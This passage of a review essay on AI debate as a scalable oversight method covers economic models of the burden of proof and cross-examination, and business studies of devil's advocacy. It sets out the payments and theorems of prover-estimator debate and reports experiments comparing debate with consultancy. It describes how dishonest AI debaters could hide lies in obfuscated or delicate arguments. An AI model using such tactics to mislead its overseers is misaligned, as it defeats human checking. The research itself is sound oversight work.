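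This reasoning favours giving the burden to the party with better access to the evidence. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, work out when a court should do so. They aim to give people such as doctors the strongest incentive to take care, and the judge in their model must treat negligence and care as equally likely before hearing the evidence. The patient and the doctor both have a basic file on the case. There is also a second file, which either of them might have.

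In one of their examples, the basic file points slightly towards a careful doctor, because it is only 0.90 times as likely after negligence as after proper care. If nobody produces the second file, the best verdict depends on who could have produced it:

| Chance that the doctor has the second file | Chance that the patient has it | Likelihood ratio for negligence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the patient's | Equal to the doctor's | 0.90 | Not liable |
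| 60% | 80% | 0.65 | Not liable |
| 80% | 60% | 1.15 | Liable |

In the last row, the doctor would probably have shown the file if it had helped, so its absence decides the case. The burden does not always fall on the better-informed party, because the basic file can outweigh the difference in access.

Demougin and Fluet also found that expectations about the burden can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to clear the doctor on the basic file alone, the doctor has no reason to produce the second file. The court can then infer nothing about negligence from its absence and is justified in clearing the doctor. If everyone expects the opposite, the doctor produces a helpful file whenever possible, and the court is justified in treating its absence as a sign of negligence. Both outcomes can be stable in the same kind of case, but one gives doctors a weaker incentive to take care.

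A rule announced in advance can steer the parties to the better outcome, and so can a judge who says during the trial who will lose if nobody adds anything. If such announcements are binding, only the better outcome remains stable. This is a good reason to tell the debaters, as well as the judge, who bears the burden.

All of this requires a judge who draws the right conclusion from silence. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) tested Shin's hypothesis with human decision makers in cases where the decisive facts were never revealed. The participants did not reason as the model assumes, and those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to split the amount at stake equally. A clear default verdict would prevent equal splits, but it wouldn't make the judge better at interpreting silence.

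### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

Shin takes the parties' information as given, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will gather it. Suppose a company may expand, shrink or stay as it is, and can pay investigators only according to its final decision. If investigators found evidence both for expanding and for shrinking, the two would cancel out and the company would stay as it is.

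If a company pays a single investigator a bonus whenever it changes course, the investigator has a reason to look for evidence on one side. Once they find some, they stop looking, because evidence on the other side would cost them the bonus. If the bonus is for staying the same, they can earn it by finding nothing. The company can avoid this problem by hiring two advocates and paying one if it expands and the other if it shrinks. Each then has a reason to search, whatever the other has found.

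This argument favours opposed interests, but it gives the advocates symmetric duties. Each has to find positive evidence for a cause, like a programmer defending one of two rival patches. A reviewer who only has to stop a patch could earn the reward without finding any evidence whenever the author's evidence falls short.

The argument also depends on how the company can pay. If it could reward each useful piece of evidence, whichever side it supported, the single investigator would have no reason to stop halfway. Partisans may be the better choice even then. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the theory to contracts that reward information, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

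Partisans also hide what they find. Kim (2015) shows that parties will pay for expert advice at prices that would deter a judge, because the judge worries that imperfect advice may lead to a wrong decision. But for the same amount of advice, a judge decides more accurately with court-appointed experts, who don't withhold unfavourable results. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) finds a similar trade-off. Advocates search harder than the judge would, and the judge can learn from their silence, but a neutral investigation is better when concealment is a serious enough problem.

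Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also reach a mixed result, using a different model. Their adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence from each side, while their neutral investigator averages a sample. The parties have better information but the investigator is unbiased, and neither method is always more accurate. Shin's strict ranking therefore does not hold under all assumptions.

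### When one side can attack the other's evidence

A critic can look for evidence that a claim is false, or can try to discredit the proposer's evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) studies what happens when a court allows a party to discredit the other side's evidence. A plaintiff, who has the burden of proof, and a defendant each decide how much effort to spend looking for evidence. There may be only one piece of evidence, which is informative but fallible, or there may also be a second, conclusive piece, which a party can withhold if it is unfavorable.

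If the plaintiff shows only the fallible piece and the defendant has no reply, the judge cannot tell whether the plaintiff is concealing the other one. Cross-examination gives a clue, because a plaintiff who is hiding something is more likely to do badly under questioning, but an honest plaintiff may do badly too.

The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail, so they choose the harshest questioning that the judge will still take seriously. If the plaintiff fails this test, the judge thinks each side is exactly 50% likely to be right. Changing the verdict after a failed test therefore makes it no more accurate on average, because it removes errors in the plaintiff's favour but adds equally many in the defendant's favour.

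The total number of errors then rises because both parties search less. The plaintiff has less to gain from finding evidence, and the defendant can cross-examine instead of looking for counterevidence. Fluet and Lanzi also sketch a case in which the defendant has no access to evidence and can only cross-examine, much like a reviewer who may only raise doubts. Verdicts get worse in that case too, because the plaintiff still searches less.

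The remedy is to let the plaintiff's lawyer ask further questions, a step called redirect examination. A cross-examiner may avoid the one question that would let the witness explain an apparent contradiction, and the plaintiff's lawyer can ask it. Because the cross-examiner expects this, it no longer pays to use a test that fails so many honest witnesses. In the numerical example, the basic piece of evidence is right 70% of the time and the decisive piece exists in half of all cases:

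| | No cross-examination | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Honest plaintiff fails the test | – | 44% | 5% |
| Concealing plaintiff fails the test | – | 85% | 55% |
| Correct verdicts | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

A judge with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. The gain from the full procedure is small and depends on what the questioning can reveal. With another set of possible tests, accuracy was 71.7% for cross-examination alone and 76.0% with redirect, both lower than with no examination. The safeguard reliably improves what the judge learns from the evidence the plaintiff has found, but it cannot guarantee that the plaintiff will search as hard as they would without examination.

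The model gives debate designers a reason not to reward a critic only for getting work rejected. Such a critic, like the cross-examiner, has an incentive to make sound evidence look suspicious, and the proposer may respond by gathering less of it. Letting the proposer reply reduces the misleading criticism more clearly than it reduces the loss of evidence.

Other models differ on the value of restricting one side to criticism. Hay and Spier argue that putting the burden on one party can save the opponent some of the expense of gathering evidence. If the judge wants to limit the expense of reaching a verdict, it may help that the critic searches less. But in *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler models debates with many issues and finds that arguments against an option have more influence than arguments for one. In his model, some arguments count against both the status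 quo and a comprehensive reform, yet still decide the debate in favour of the status quo. If human judges behaved this way, a critic defending a default rejection would benefit both from arguing against an option and from defending the status quo.

### Rival plans and devil's advocates

Research on business decisions offers the closest human comparison between symmetric and asymmetric roles. In dialectical inquiry, two sides present rival plans and debate them. In devil's advocacy, one side presents a plan and the other only criticises it. Dialectical inquiry resembles a debate between models defending rival patches, and devil's advocacy resembles a debate between an author and a reviewer.

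Cosier identified this difference as the central question. Several field studies suggested that dialectical inquiry helps with strategic decisions, but other studies indicated that devil's advocacy might be better. If the benefit comes from criticism alone, a second plan is unnecessary.

Participants in these experiments usually plan for a company described in a written case. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, they produced alternative strategies and recommendations after receiving an expert's analysis, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical inquiry treatment. Some received the material in writing and others on videotape. Earlier experiments of this kind had conflicting results.

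Both methods look better than no organised opposition. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both better than relying on expert advice without conflict. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, note a similar advantage over groups that simply sought consensus.

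Schweiger and Sandberg then looked for an explanation by using new data to compare each group's work with the average of what its members had produced individually. Groups using either form of conflict produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than this average, while consensus groups did not. So the opposition seems to have helped groups use abilities that their members already had. This is encouraging for debate in general, but it doesn't favour either method over the other.

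*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which final-year business students and experienced managers played a business simulation called the Executive Game. Dialectical inquiry, which uses rival plans, led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants were also more satisfied with it, contrary to earlier experiments. These results are direct evidence against the idea that a pure critic is always enough, though Cosier had cited studies that favoured the critic.

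Dialectical inquiry may produce a better plan because the group has a second plan to work with, even if the argument itself is no better. The group can choose between the two plans or combine their best parts, whereas a devil's advocate leaves it with one plan and a list of its faults. Similarly, if a software team ends up with better code after comparing two patches, the second patch may have helped more than anything the programmers said about the first.

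These experiments also measured the quality of a plan that participants worked on together, as assessed by raters or a simulation, rather than a judge's accuracy. In an AI debate, the judge knows less than the debaters and has to accept or reject an answer without improving it. A method that produces a better business plan could still leave an outsider unable to tell a sound plan from a faulty one.

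Whether dissent is sincere also matters. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups the members initially preferred the same option, while in others they disagreed, and some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the groups' bias towards seeking information that supported their existing preference more than devil's advocacy did, and the members' confidence helped to explain the difference.

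The result suggests that assigning somebody to object is a weak substitute for finding somebody who disagrees. It does not show the effect of criticism alone, because a sincere dissenter also prefers another option. Dialectical inquiry can be just as artificial if the organisers assign the rival plan. A critic who is free to agree with the proposer and objects only after finding a flaw would be closer to a sincere dissenter than a devil's advocate is.

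Experiments with people therefore support organised opposition better than they support any particular division of duties. The economic models make a stronger case for two specific rules: the parties should be told who will lose if nobody produces evidence, and the proposer should be allowed to answer an attack on the evidence. Requiring the opponent to defend a rival answer as well is useful when the group has too few good options, because it adds one. When the group already has an option and needs to know whether to trust it, an opponent who can find and demonstrate a flaw is more useful, as long as the opponent finds flaws often enough for an unchallenged claim to deserve belief.

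## How prover-estimator debate divides the work

Even an excellent critic cannot find the flaws in an obfuscated argument, so prover-estimator debate gives the second debater, the estimator, an easier task. The estimator only assigns probabilities to claims, and the rules penalize it for unjustified doubt.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of the protocol's 2025 version. Their revision also redefines stability, the property an argument must have for an honest proposer, which they call the prover, to be sure of a reward.

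### The steps and the payments

The models debate a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patch works. Beforehand, the designers choose *d*, the number of times the proposer will split a claim into subclaims, and ρ, a number no smaller than 1 that limits how delicate an honest argument may be. The reward ratio, *r*, equals 1/ρ. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers yes or no.
2. The estimator gives a probability *p* that the right answer is yes. A computer draws a yes or a no at random with that probability. If the draw matches the proposer's answer, the proposer earns *r*^(*d*+1).
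3. The proposer says whether *p* is too low (*a* = 1), too high (*a* = −1) or about right (*a* = 0).
4. The proposer splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A rule *M*, agreed in advance, works out the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
5. The estimator gives joint probabilities for the subclaims, which means a probability for each of the 2^*q* possible patterns of true and false.
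6. The computer draws one pattern *z* with these probabilities and applies the rule, so that *M*(*z*) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The proposer earns *r*^*k* × *a* × (*M*(*z*) − *p*), where *k* is the number of splits left, counting this one.
7. The proposer chooses one subclaim, and the estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new *p*. If any splits remain, the debate returns to step 3.
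8. After the last split, the proposer says whether the new *p* is too low, too high or about right. A human judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true (*h* = 1) or false (*h* = 0), and the proposer earns *a* × (*h* − *p*).

The proposer's total is therefore

*R* = *r*^(*d*+1) *I* + Σ *r*^*k* *a*_*k* (*M*(*z*_*k*) − *p*_*k*) + *a*_0 (*h* − *p*_0),

where *I* is 1 if the first draw matched the proposer's answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the splits. The estimator receives −*R*.

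Step 6 checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the estimator gives a patch a 10% chance of working, but its joint probabilities for the subclaims imply a 40% chance. A proposer that said the 10% was too low gains 0.3 × *r*^*k* on average, while one that said it was too high loses the same amount, so the proposer benefits from spotting an inconsistency only if it also gets the direction right.

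Each reward is weighted ρ times as heavily as the one before it. The last reward, which depends on the human judge, counts the most, although the judge looks at only one subclaim.

### A patch with four functions

Suppose a patch works only if all four of its functions are correct. The proposer splits the claim once, so *d* = 1, and the designers set ρ = 4 and *r* = 1/4. The initial answer is then worth up to 1/16, the consistency check up to 1/4 and the human check up to 1.

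In the first case, one of the patch's four functions is faulty. The patch fails an overall test, so both models know that something is wrong, but neither can work out which function it is. The proposer answers that the patch works anyway. The estimator gives this a probability of 0%, so the computer draws a "no" and the proposer earns no reward for its answer. When the proposer lists the four functions, the estimator replies that exactly one is faulty and that each is equally likely. This rules out all four being correct, which agrees with the 0%, so the proposer earns no reward from the consistency check either.

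Each function now has a 75% chance of being correct. The proposer picks one at random and calls the 75% too low. Three times out of four, the judge finds that the function is correct and the proposer gains 0.25. Otherwise it loses 0.75. On average, it earns

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Calling the 75% too high also earns nothing on average. The proposer would have earned 1/16 by admitting at the start that the patch was faulty.

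In the second case, all four functions are correct, but the estimator gives the same replies. The honest proposer gains nothing from the first two rewards. But the judge will find whichever function it picks correct, so the proposer is certain to gain 0.25 by saying that the 75% is too low. An honest estimator would have said 100% at the start, agreed that all four functions were correct, and lost only 1/16.

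The estimator cannot reduce its loss by changing its judgment halfway. If it gives the patch a 0% chance and then accepts all four functions, the proposer receives a reward of 1/4 × (1 − 0) at the consistency check.

| What happens | Initial answer | Consistency check | Human check | Proposer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function is faulty and the proposer lies | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 |
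| All are correct and the estimator doubts throughout | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All are correct and the estimator doubts the patch, then accepts every function | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| All are correct and the estimator is honest | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |

The stakes must rise, or the estimator could do better by being dishonest. If all three losses had a weight of 1, an honest estimator would lose 1 on a working patch, while one that falsely doubted it throughout would lose only 0.25.

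### What the theorems guarantee

Completeness is the guarantee for an honest proposer. Suppose the proposer knows the right answer to every claim and subclaim in its argument, and the argument is stable. Then its expected reward satisfies

E[*R*] ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

whatever the estimator does, even if the estimator has unlimited computing power. With the settings in the patch example, this is 1/16.

Stability limits how much small errors about the subclaims can add up. Let ε be the estimator's largest error about any single subclaim. The argument is ρ-stable if the error about the whole claim can never exceed ρε, however the estimator combines its errors. For four functions that must all be correct, ρ is 4. The estimator can spread one imaginary fault evenly over the four functions, so that it is off by only 25 percentage points about each function but by 100 percentage points about the patch.

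For a single split, the proof of completeness takes one line of algebra. Suppose the patch works. Let *e* be the estimator's error about the patch and *e*′ its largest error about any function. Compared with an honest estimator, it saves *r*²*e* on the initial answer. At the consistency check it saves at most *r*(ρ*e*′ − *e*), because of stability. At the human check it loses *e*′, because the proposer picks the function with the largest error. Since *r*ρ = 1, the total is

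*r*²*e* + *r*(ρ*e*′ − *e*) − *e*′ = (*r*² − *r*)*e*,

which is negative for any error at all. In the example, *e* = 1 and the total is −3/16, the difference between paying 1/16 and paying 1/4.

Soundness is the protection against a dishonest proposer. For every strategy the proposer might use, and any small tolerance η, some strategy for the estimator ensures that

E[*R*] < P(the proposer's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

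where the average is over the whole range of questions. A proposer that is right only half the time can therefore expect about half of what an honest one is guaranteed.

For the proof to hold, the estimator only has to give probabilities that the proposer cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. It does not have to know which subclaims are false. The proposer's calls of "too low" and "too high" are then no better than guesses, so it gets almost no reward from the consistency checks and the human check. Its only other reward is for the initial answer, which depends on that answer being right.

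This reasoning does not depend on whether the proposer's argument is stable, so a dishonest proposer gains nothing by building an unstable argument full of claims that nobody can check. Stability matters only for completeness, because it prevents the estimator from hiding a large lie about the conclusion in small errors about the subclaims. If developers wrongly assume that honest arguments will be stable, they may fail to reward good work, but under the theorem they still won't reward bad work.

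To show that a suitable estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities for every pattern of answers. Whenever a test based on the proposer's own choices can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. The process must end after a limited number of adjustments, but it is impractical because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but does not establish whether training would find it.

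"Fairly small" depends on the number of subclaims. The bound on the estimator's size is of the order

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²,

where *n* is the length of the question, and the estimator may run the proposer's model at every step of its calculation. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 4,096 for four subclaims, about 134 million for nine, and about 10^18 for twenty. Extra splits are costly too, because η has to be small compared with the honest proposer's reward. With ρ = 4, going from one split to five reduces that reward from 1/16 to 1/4,096, and shrinking η in proportion makes the bound about 65,000 times larger.

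As long as *q* stays constant, this meets the efficiency condition in the 2025 safety case sketch from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The condition is that the estimator should need at most polynomially more computing power than the proposer. It allows very large constants, so a protocol that meets it could still need too much computing power to be practical.

The two guarantees together describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a strategy first and the estimator then chooses its best reply. Suppose the proposer lacks the necessary knowledge on at most 1% of questions and lacks a stable argument on at most another 1%. If training comes close enough to this equilibrium, the proposer answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. This is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer about any particular patch.

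### Robust and delicate arguments

The kind of support a claim has affects ρ. Suppose everyone agrees that a drug works if most of nine trials support it, and the estimator falsely denies that the drug works. It must claim that enough of the supporting trials are unsound to overturn the majority. The false denial is hardest to expose if the estimator spreads the made-up failures evenly over the supporting trials.

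| True state of the evidence | Failures needed to overturn the claim | Estimator's error about each supporting trial | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine trials support the drug | 5 of 9 | 56% | 1.8 |
| Seven support it | 3 of 7 | 43% | 2.3 |
| Six support it | 2 of 6 | 33% | 3 |
| Five support it | 1 of 5 | 20% | 5 |
| All nine support it, and the rule requires all nine | 1 of 9 | 11% | 9 |

When all nine trials support the drug and a majority is enough, a lying estimator has to be badly wrong about some trial, and the proposer can take that trial to the judge. When the claim depends on a bare majority, the estimator can lie without being off by more than 20% on any one trial. When all nine trials are necessary, an error of 11% is enough. ρ is the reciprocal of the smallest error that allows the lie.

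*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out the general pattern using fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that is the same as ρ. An argument with *n* parts that must all be true has a sensitivity of *n*. A majority vote with two-thirds in favour has a sensitivity of about 4, even if it covers hundreds of trials.

The first version of the protocol set ρ below 1, so errors would have to shrink as they pass from the subclaims to the conclusion. This is impossible if the estimator's errors can occur together. For example, an estimator might assign a 10% chance that all the trials are worthless. Its estimates are then off by 10% for each trial and also for the drug. The revision lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each split and adjusts the stakes accordingly.

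The majority rule also has to be a good reason to believe the claim. If five of the trials use the same faulty database, each may appear to support the drug, but together they provide little more evidence than one trial. The sensitivity calculation cannot reveal this problem because it takes the rule *M* as given.

Requiring robust support also conflicts with limiting the number of subclaims. More trials can make a conclusion less dependent on each one, but every extra trial multiplies the main factor in the bound on the estimator's size by eight. The easiest case is a few pieces of evidence that all agree. For example, with three trials that all support the drug, ρ is only 1.5.

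### Doubt without a located flaw

The prover has to give an argument that still holds if any one part is wrong, and has to choose where the debate continues. The estimator can doubt the conclusion without saying where the flaw is. In the factoring example, it could spread its doubt over all the intervals instead of guessing which one contains a factor.

The estimator has to put a number on its doubt about a long argument and distribute that doubt over the subclaims so that the numbers agree, whereas a critic could reject the argument just because some step might be wrong. If the argument is sound and stable, at least one of the estimator's numbers will be far enough from the truth for the prover to gain from the error. A reviewer who objected to every patch would therefore lose points on the good ones.

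The proposer has more to prove when it claims that everything is correct. To show that a patch works, it has to establish that all four functions are correct, and ρ is 4. It can show that the patch is faulty by establishing that one particular function is faulty. Errors about the other three functions wouldn't change that conclusion, so ρ is 1, the lowest possible value.

Unlike a reviewer, the estimator gives no reasons. If it knows an input that crashes the patch, it cannot show the judge that input and can only lower the probability it assigns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the 2018 game's exchange of argument and counterargument. The human judge in their protocol therefore answers the question about the last subclaim without hearing rebuttals that might help.

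The estimator also has to know what the proposer knows. Suppose the proposer knows that the third function is the faulty one, but the estimator still gives each function a 75% chance of being correct. The proposer can choose the third function, claim that 75% is too high, and earn 0.75 when the judge finds the fault. A proposer whose original answer was false would then earn twelve times what an honest proposer is guaranteed, so high earnings would no longer be a sign of honesty.

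In the theorem, the estimator can run the proposer's strategy, see which subclaim it would choose, and adjust the probabilities to match. In the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving explains that the setting assumes two copies of the same model or two very similar ones. A much stronger or very different proposer may find arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. Irving writes that any such protocol needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant". Giving the estimator access to the proposer's reasoning might help, but the rules of the debate cannot enforce this condition on the models.

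### Correct arguments that earn too little

Because of this protection, the protocol may not reward a correct argument that is too delicate. Suppose a working patch has twenty functions that must all be correct, but the designers have kept *r* = 1/4. An estimator that says exactly one is faulty is only 5% wrong about each function. It then loses 0.05 for its false doubt, less than the 0.0625 it would lose by being honest, so the honest proposer can no longer count on its 1/16.

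Setting ρ to 20 would restore the guarantee but reduce it to 1/400. As ρ and the number of splits increase, the difference in reward between honest and dishonest proposers becomes so small that developers need a huge number of debates to detect it.

This is awkward for software, because a program often fails if any one part fails. The proposer could instead offer evidence about the patch as a whole, such as several independent test suites that all pass. This evidence is more robust, but it supports the slightly different claim that the patch usually works, and an attacker may need only one rare input on which it fails.

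In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes thought the protocol did not solve the examples in the original description, because the difficulty there was to accept large honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones. Barnes also objected that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

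That objection applied to the 2025 definition, which allowed no growth in errors. The corrected definition allows a short chain of necessary steps, with a higher ρ and a smaller reward. The objection still holds for long chains. But Barnes left open the possibility that stable arguments might be more common than the 2019 physics debates suggested, since the honest debaters could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

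A better protocol would not easily remove the cost. Li and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the correction, prove a lower bound for any protocol that can learn about the basic claims only by asking for human judgements. If an argument has a sensitivity of ρ at each of *d* splits, a checker that is wrong with probability at most δ needs at least

(1 − 2δ)ρ^*d*

judgements. Consider a proof with 1,024 steps that all have to be correct, split in half ten times. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, so ρ^*d* is 1,024. To be right 90% of the time, the checker needs about 820 judgements, which is hardly better than checking the whole proof. The ten-round search described earlier avoids this only because the critic there knows where the mistake is.

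Robust arguments can save a lot of work. Suppose an argument splits each claim into 99 subclaims, one per published paper, and does this five levels deep (*d* = 5). It has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If two-thirds of the papers support each claim, the sensitivity ρ is about 4 per level, so ρ^*d* is only about 1,000.

Li and colleagues also designed a protocol that matches this lower bound. It lets the critic, called Bob, reject an argument by showing that its sensitivity exceeds the permitted ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most to the conclusion. Suppose the proposer says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it cites must then fail to support the claim, so checking one at random exposes the lie at least 25% of the time. Sixteen independent draws expose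 it about 99% of the time.

This version again gives the critic control of the topic, and the critic needs to understand only the argument's structure, without estimating whether each part is true. Its guarantees are also stronger, because they hold for every question rather than on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. But both protocols work for the same class of arguments. Someone who knows that 50 out of 99 papers support a claim may be right and will still lose under the new rules if ρ is set at 4.

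Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could get around the limit by supplying computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to be delicate, and debating only the claims that rest on noisy evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all important questions divide neatly into these two kinds.

### Recommendations for experiments

The protocol paper's appendix gives three recommendations, based on the theory, for experiments with language models. The first, described earlier, is to divide the duties between a proposer and a critic.

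The second is to make the debaters' uncertainty explicit. Researchers could ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability it assigns to the word "yes". Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having both debaters estimate the probability that each step of an argument is true, then comparing their estimates.

However, the protocol requires researchers to ask about combinations of steps as well as each step separately. In the patch example, the estimator considered each of the four functions 75% likely to be correct. Those estimates are compatible with any probability from 0% to 75% that the whole patch works. If researchers treated them as independent, the probability would be about 32%, which contradicts the estimator's initial estimate of 0%. A lying proposer could then receive about 0.08 on average at the consistency check, more than the 1/16 that an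 honest proposer receives from an honest estimator.

The third recommendation is to update the estimator several times for each proposer update. The soundness theorem assumes that the estimator replies well to the proposer's current strategy. If training updated both equally often, it might reward the proposer for tricks that the estimator had not yet learned to counter. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable and tractable when honesty is a dominant strategy, as it is in their own protocol.

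UK AISI built its safety case sketch around prover-estimator debate before the first paper appeared. The sketch covers an AI system that a developer uses internally for research tasks that take people five to fifteen days. To rely on the protocol, the developer would have to show that training had brought both models close to the best play available to them. UK AISI had only weak evidence that this is feasible. Stackelberg equilibria are easy to compute in small games whose strategies fit in a table, but debates between language models are far larger. A model might also avoid trying some successful strategies during training, or have knowledge it cannot easily turn into an explicit argument.

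Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that debate theory largely leaves out how models learn to debate. In their model, the debaters have to infer the judge's standards from one verdict per question. For some problems, opposed debaters never learn to give the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

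The results also suggest that training could be very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that cooperating debaters can learn after *m* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which *k* wrong verdicts lead to on the order of *m* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each example, the error rate can settle at the rate of wrong labels. The game Lechner and colleagues study is simpler than prover-estimator debate and uses yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded rewards, so the numbers do not carry over directly. But the largest reward in prover-estimator debate also depends on a single human judgement, which the theorems assume is right.

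## Two proposers compared with one proposer and one critic

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments that come close to directly comparing debates between two rival proposers with debates between a proposer and a critic. They ran both kinds of debate with the same models on the same tasks and gave each kind its own baselines.

### Sixteen comparisons with consultancy

In the two-proposer debates, each debater wrote a solution, and the judge saw both solutions along with the arguments. In the single-proposer debates, one debater wrote a solution and a critic discussed it. The debaters chose their own positions, so a critic could agree with the proposer. After the solution stage, the debaters gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches.

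Each kind of debate had a matching consultancy, with one or two proposers. In a third condition, the judge saw the solutions but no speeches.

GPT-5-mini debated before the weaker GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B before Qwen3-4B. Half the tasks were Python programming problems marked by automated tests. The other half came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Elasky and Nakasako also varied how the debaters produced their speeches, using either the first attempt or the highest-scoring of four. This made 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy. They give the totals and the results for two proposers, and the results for a single proposer follow by subtraction:

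| | Debate worse | No clear difference | Debate better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proposers | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| One proposer and one critic | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 1 |

Debate with two proposers and debate with a proposer and a critic did almost equally badly. Debate beat consultancy only on the puzzles, when the GPT-5 models argued as proposer and critic and used the best of four speeches. The judge was then right 80.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for consultancy. When the same models used their first-attempt speeches, the judge was right 72.6% of the time with debate and 78.0% with consultancy.

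With one proposer and one critic, choosing among four speeches helped debate more than consultancy on the puzzles, by 10.5 points for the GPT-5 models and 8.8 for Qwen. On code, it favoured consultancy by about two points. All four differences were statistically significant, but none of the four corresponding differences with two proposers was. A critic may therefore make better use of extra effort on hard tasks like the puzzles, but the result reversed on code, which was easier.

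On code, the judges were significantly more accurate when they saw only the solutions than after either kind of debate. On the puzzles, the solutions alone worked as well as the best format with speeches. Seeing a stronger model's answer helped a weak judge, but the speeches added no measurable benefit.

### When both proposers are wrong

The worst results came from two-proposer debates about code between the GPT-5 models. The judge accepted wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw only the solutions, 39% after consultancy, and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, it reached the right verdict 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate.

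Elasky and Nakasako explain this by the impression two confident rivals give that one of them must be right. If two programmers defend patches that both crash the server, and each has a reply to every objection, an engineer listening to them may conclude that one of the patches works. The rules allowed the judge to reject both solutions, but it seldom did after a debate. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave on the solutions alone, while debate changed 21%. About three-quarters of the changes after debate were for the worse.

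Their preliminary data suggest another explanation, that the judges tended to call both solutions correct. A judge who accepts both patches has not concluded that one programmer must be right and the other wrong. Removing the second proposer should help if rivalry misleads the judge, but a judge who is too willing to accept patches will also accept a single bad one from a persuasive author.

The two proposers also had little reason to attack each other, because the judge assessed each solution separately and both could win. *When does debate help a weak judge* later gave this as the experimenters' reason for abandoning the design. We can therefore learn little from their results about a zero-sum contest like the 2018 game.

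### Faulty tests in the code benchmark

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues instead attributed the 90% figure to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last. A range from 1 to 10 January should therefore have ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten entries, and the judge accepted both solutions, but the test failed them. The experiment would have counted this as the judge accepting two wrong solutions, even though the judge had read the instructions correctly.

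The two accounts give different versions of the benchmark as the source of the figures. The original BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, and in February Elasky and Nakasako reported broken tests in 171 of them and ambiguous instructions in 208. They labelled their code results "BigCodeBench+", their name for a cleaned version, and released version 0.1.0 of it with the post. That label covers the false positive rates of 90%, 39% and 30% and the accuracies of 11% and 62%. The May paper attributes the 90% and 30% rates to "BCB v0.1.2", where "BCB" is its name for the original benchmark, and does not mention the other three figures.

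The figures are older than BigCodeBench+ 1.0.0, the more thorough revision described in the May paper. That revision changed 768 tasks, left 368 unchanged and removed four. Elasky and colleagues do not report rerunning the two-proposer debates on it.

The same tests scored debate and consultancy, so faulty tests alone cannot explain why debate did so much worse. They could explain it if debate also helped the judge recognise solutions that met the instructions. The judge would then accept more correct code that the tests wrongly failed, and those decisions would count as false positives. The effect could be large. Both solutions passed in 82% of the coding rounds with these models, so failed solutions were fairly rare, and correct code with a faulty test could make up a large share of them.

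The puzzles do not have this problem, because a solution counts as correct only if it matches the answer grid exactly. Only four of the eight two-proposer comparisons used code, so at least two of the six losses came from the puzzles. This shows that two-proposer debate sometimes made these judges worse, but the 90% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

### One proposer and a critic who may agree

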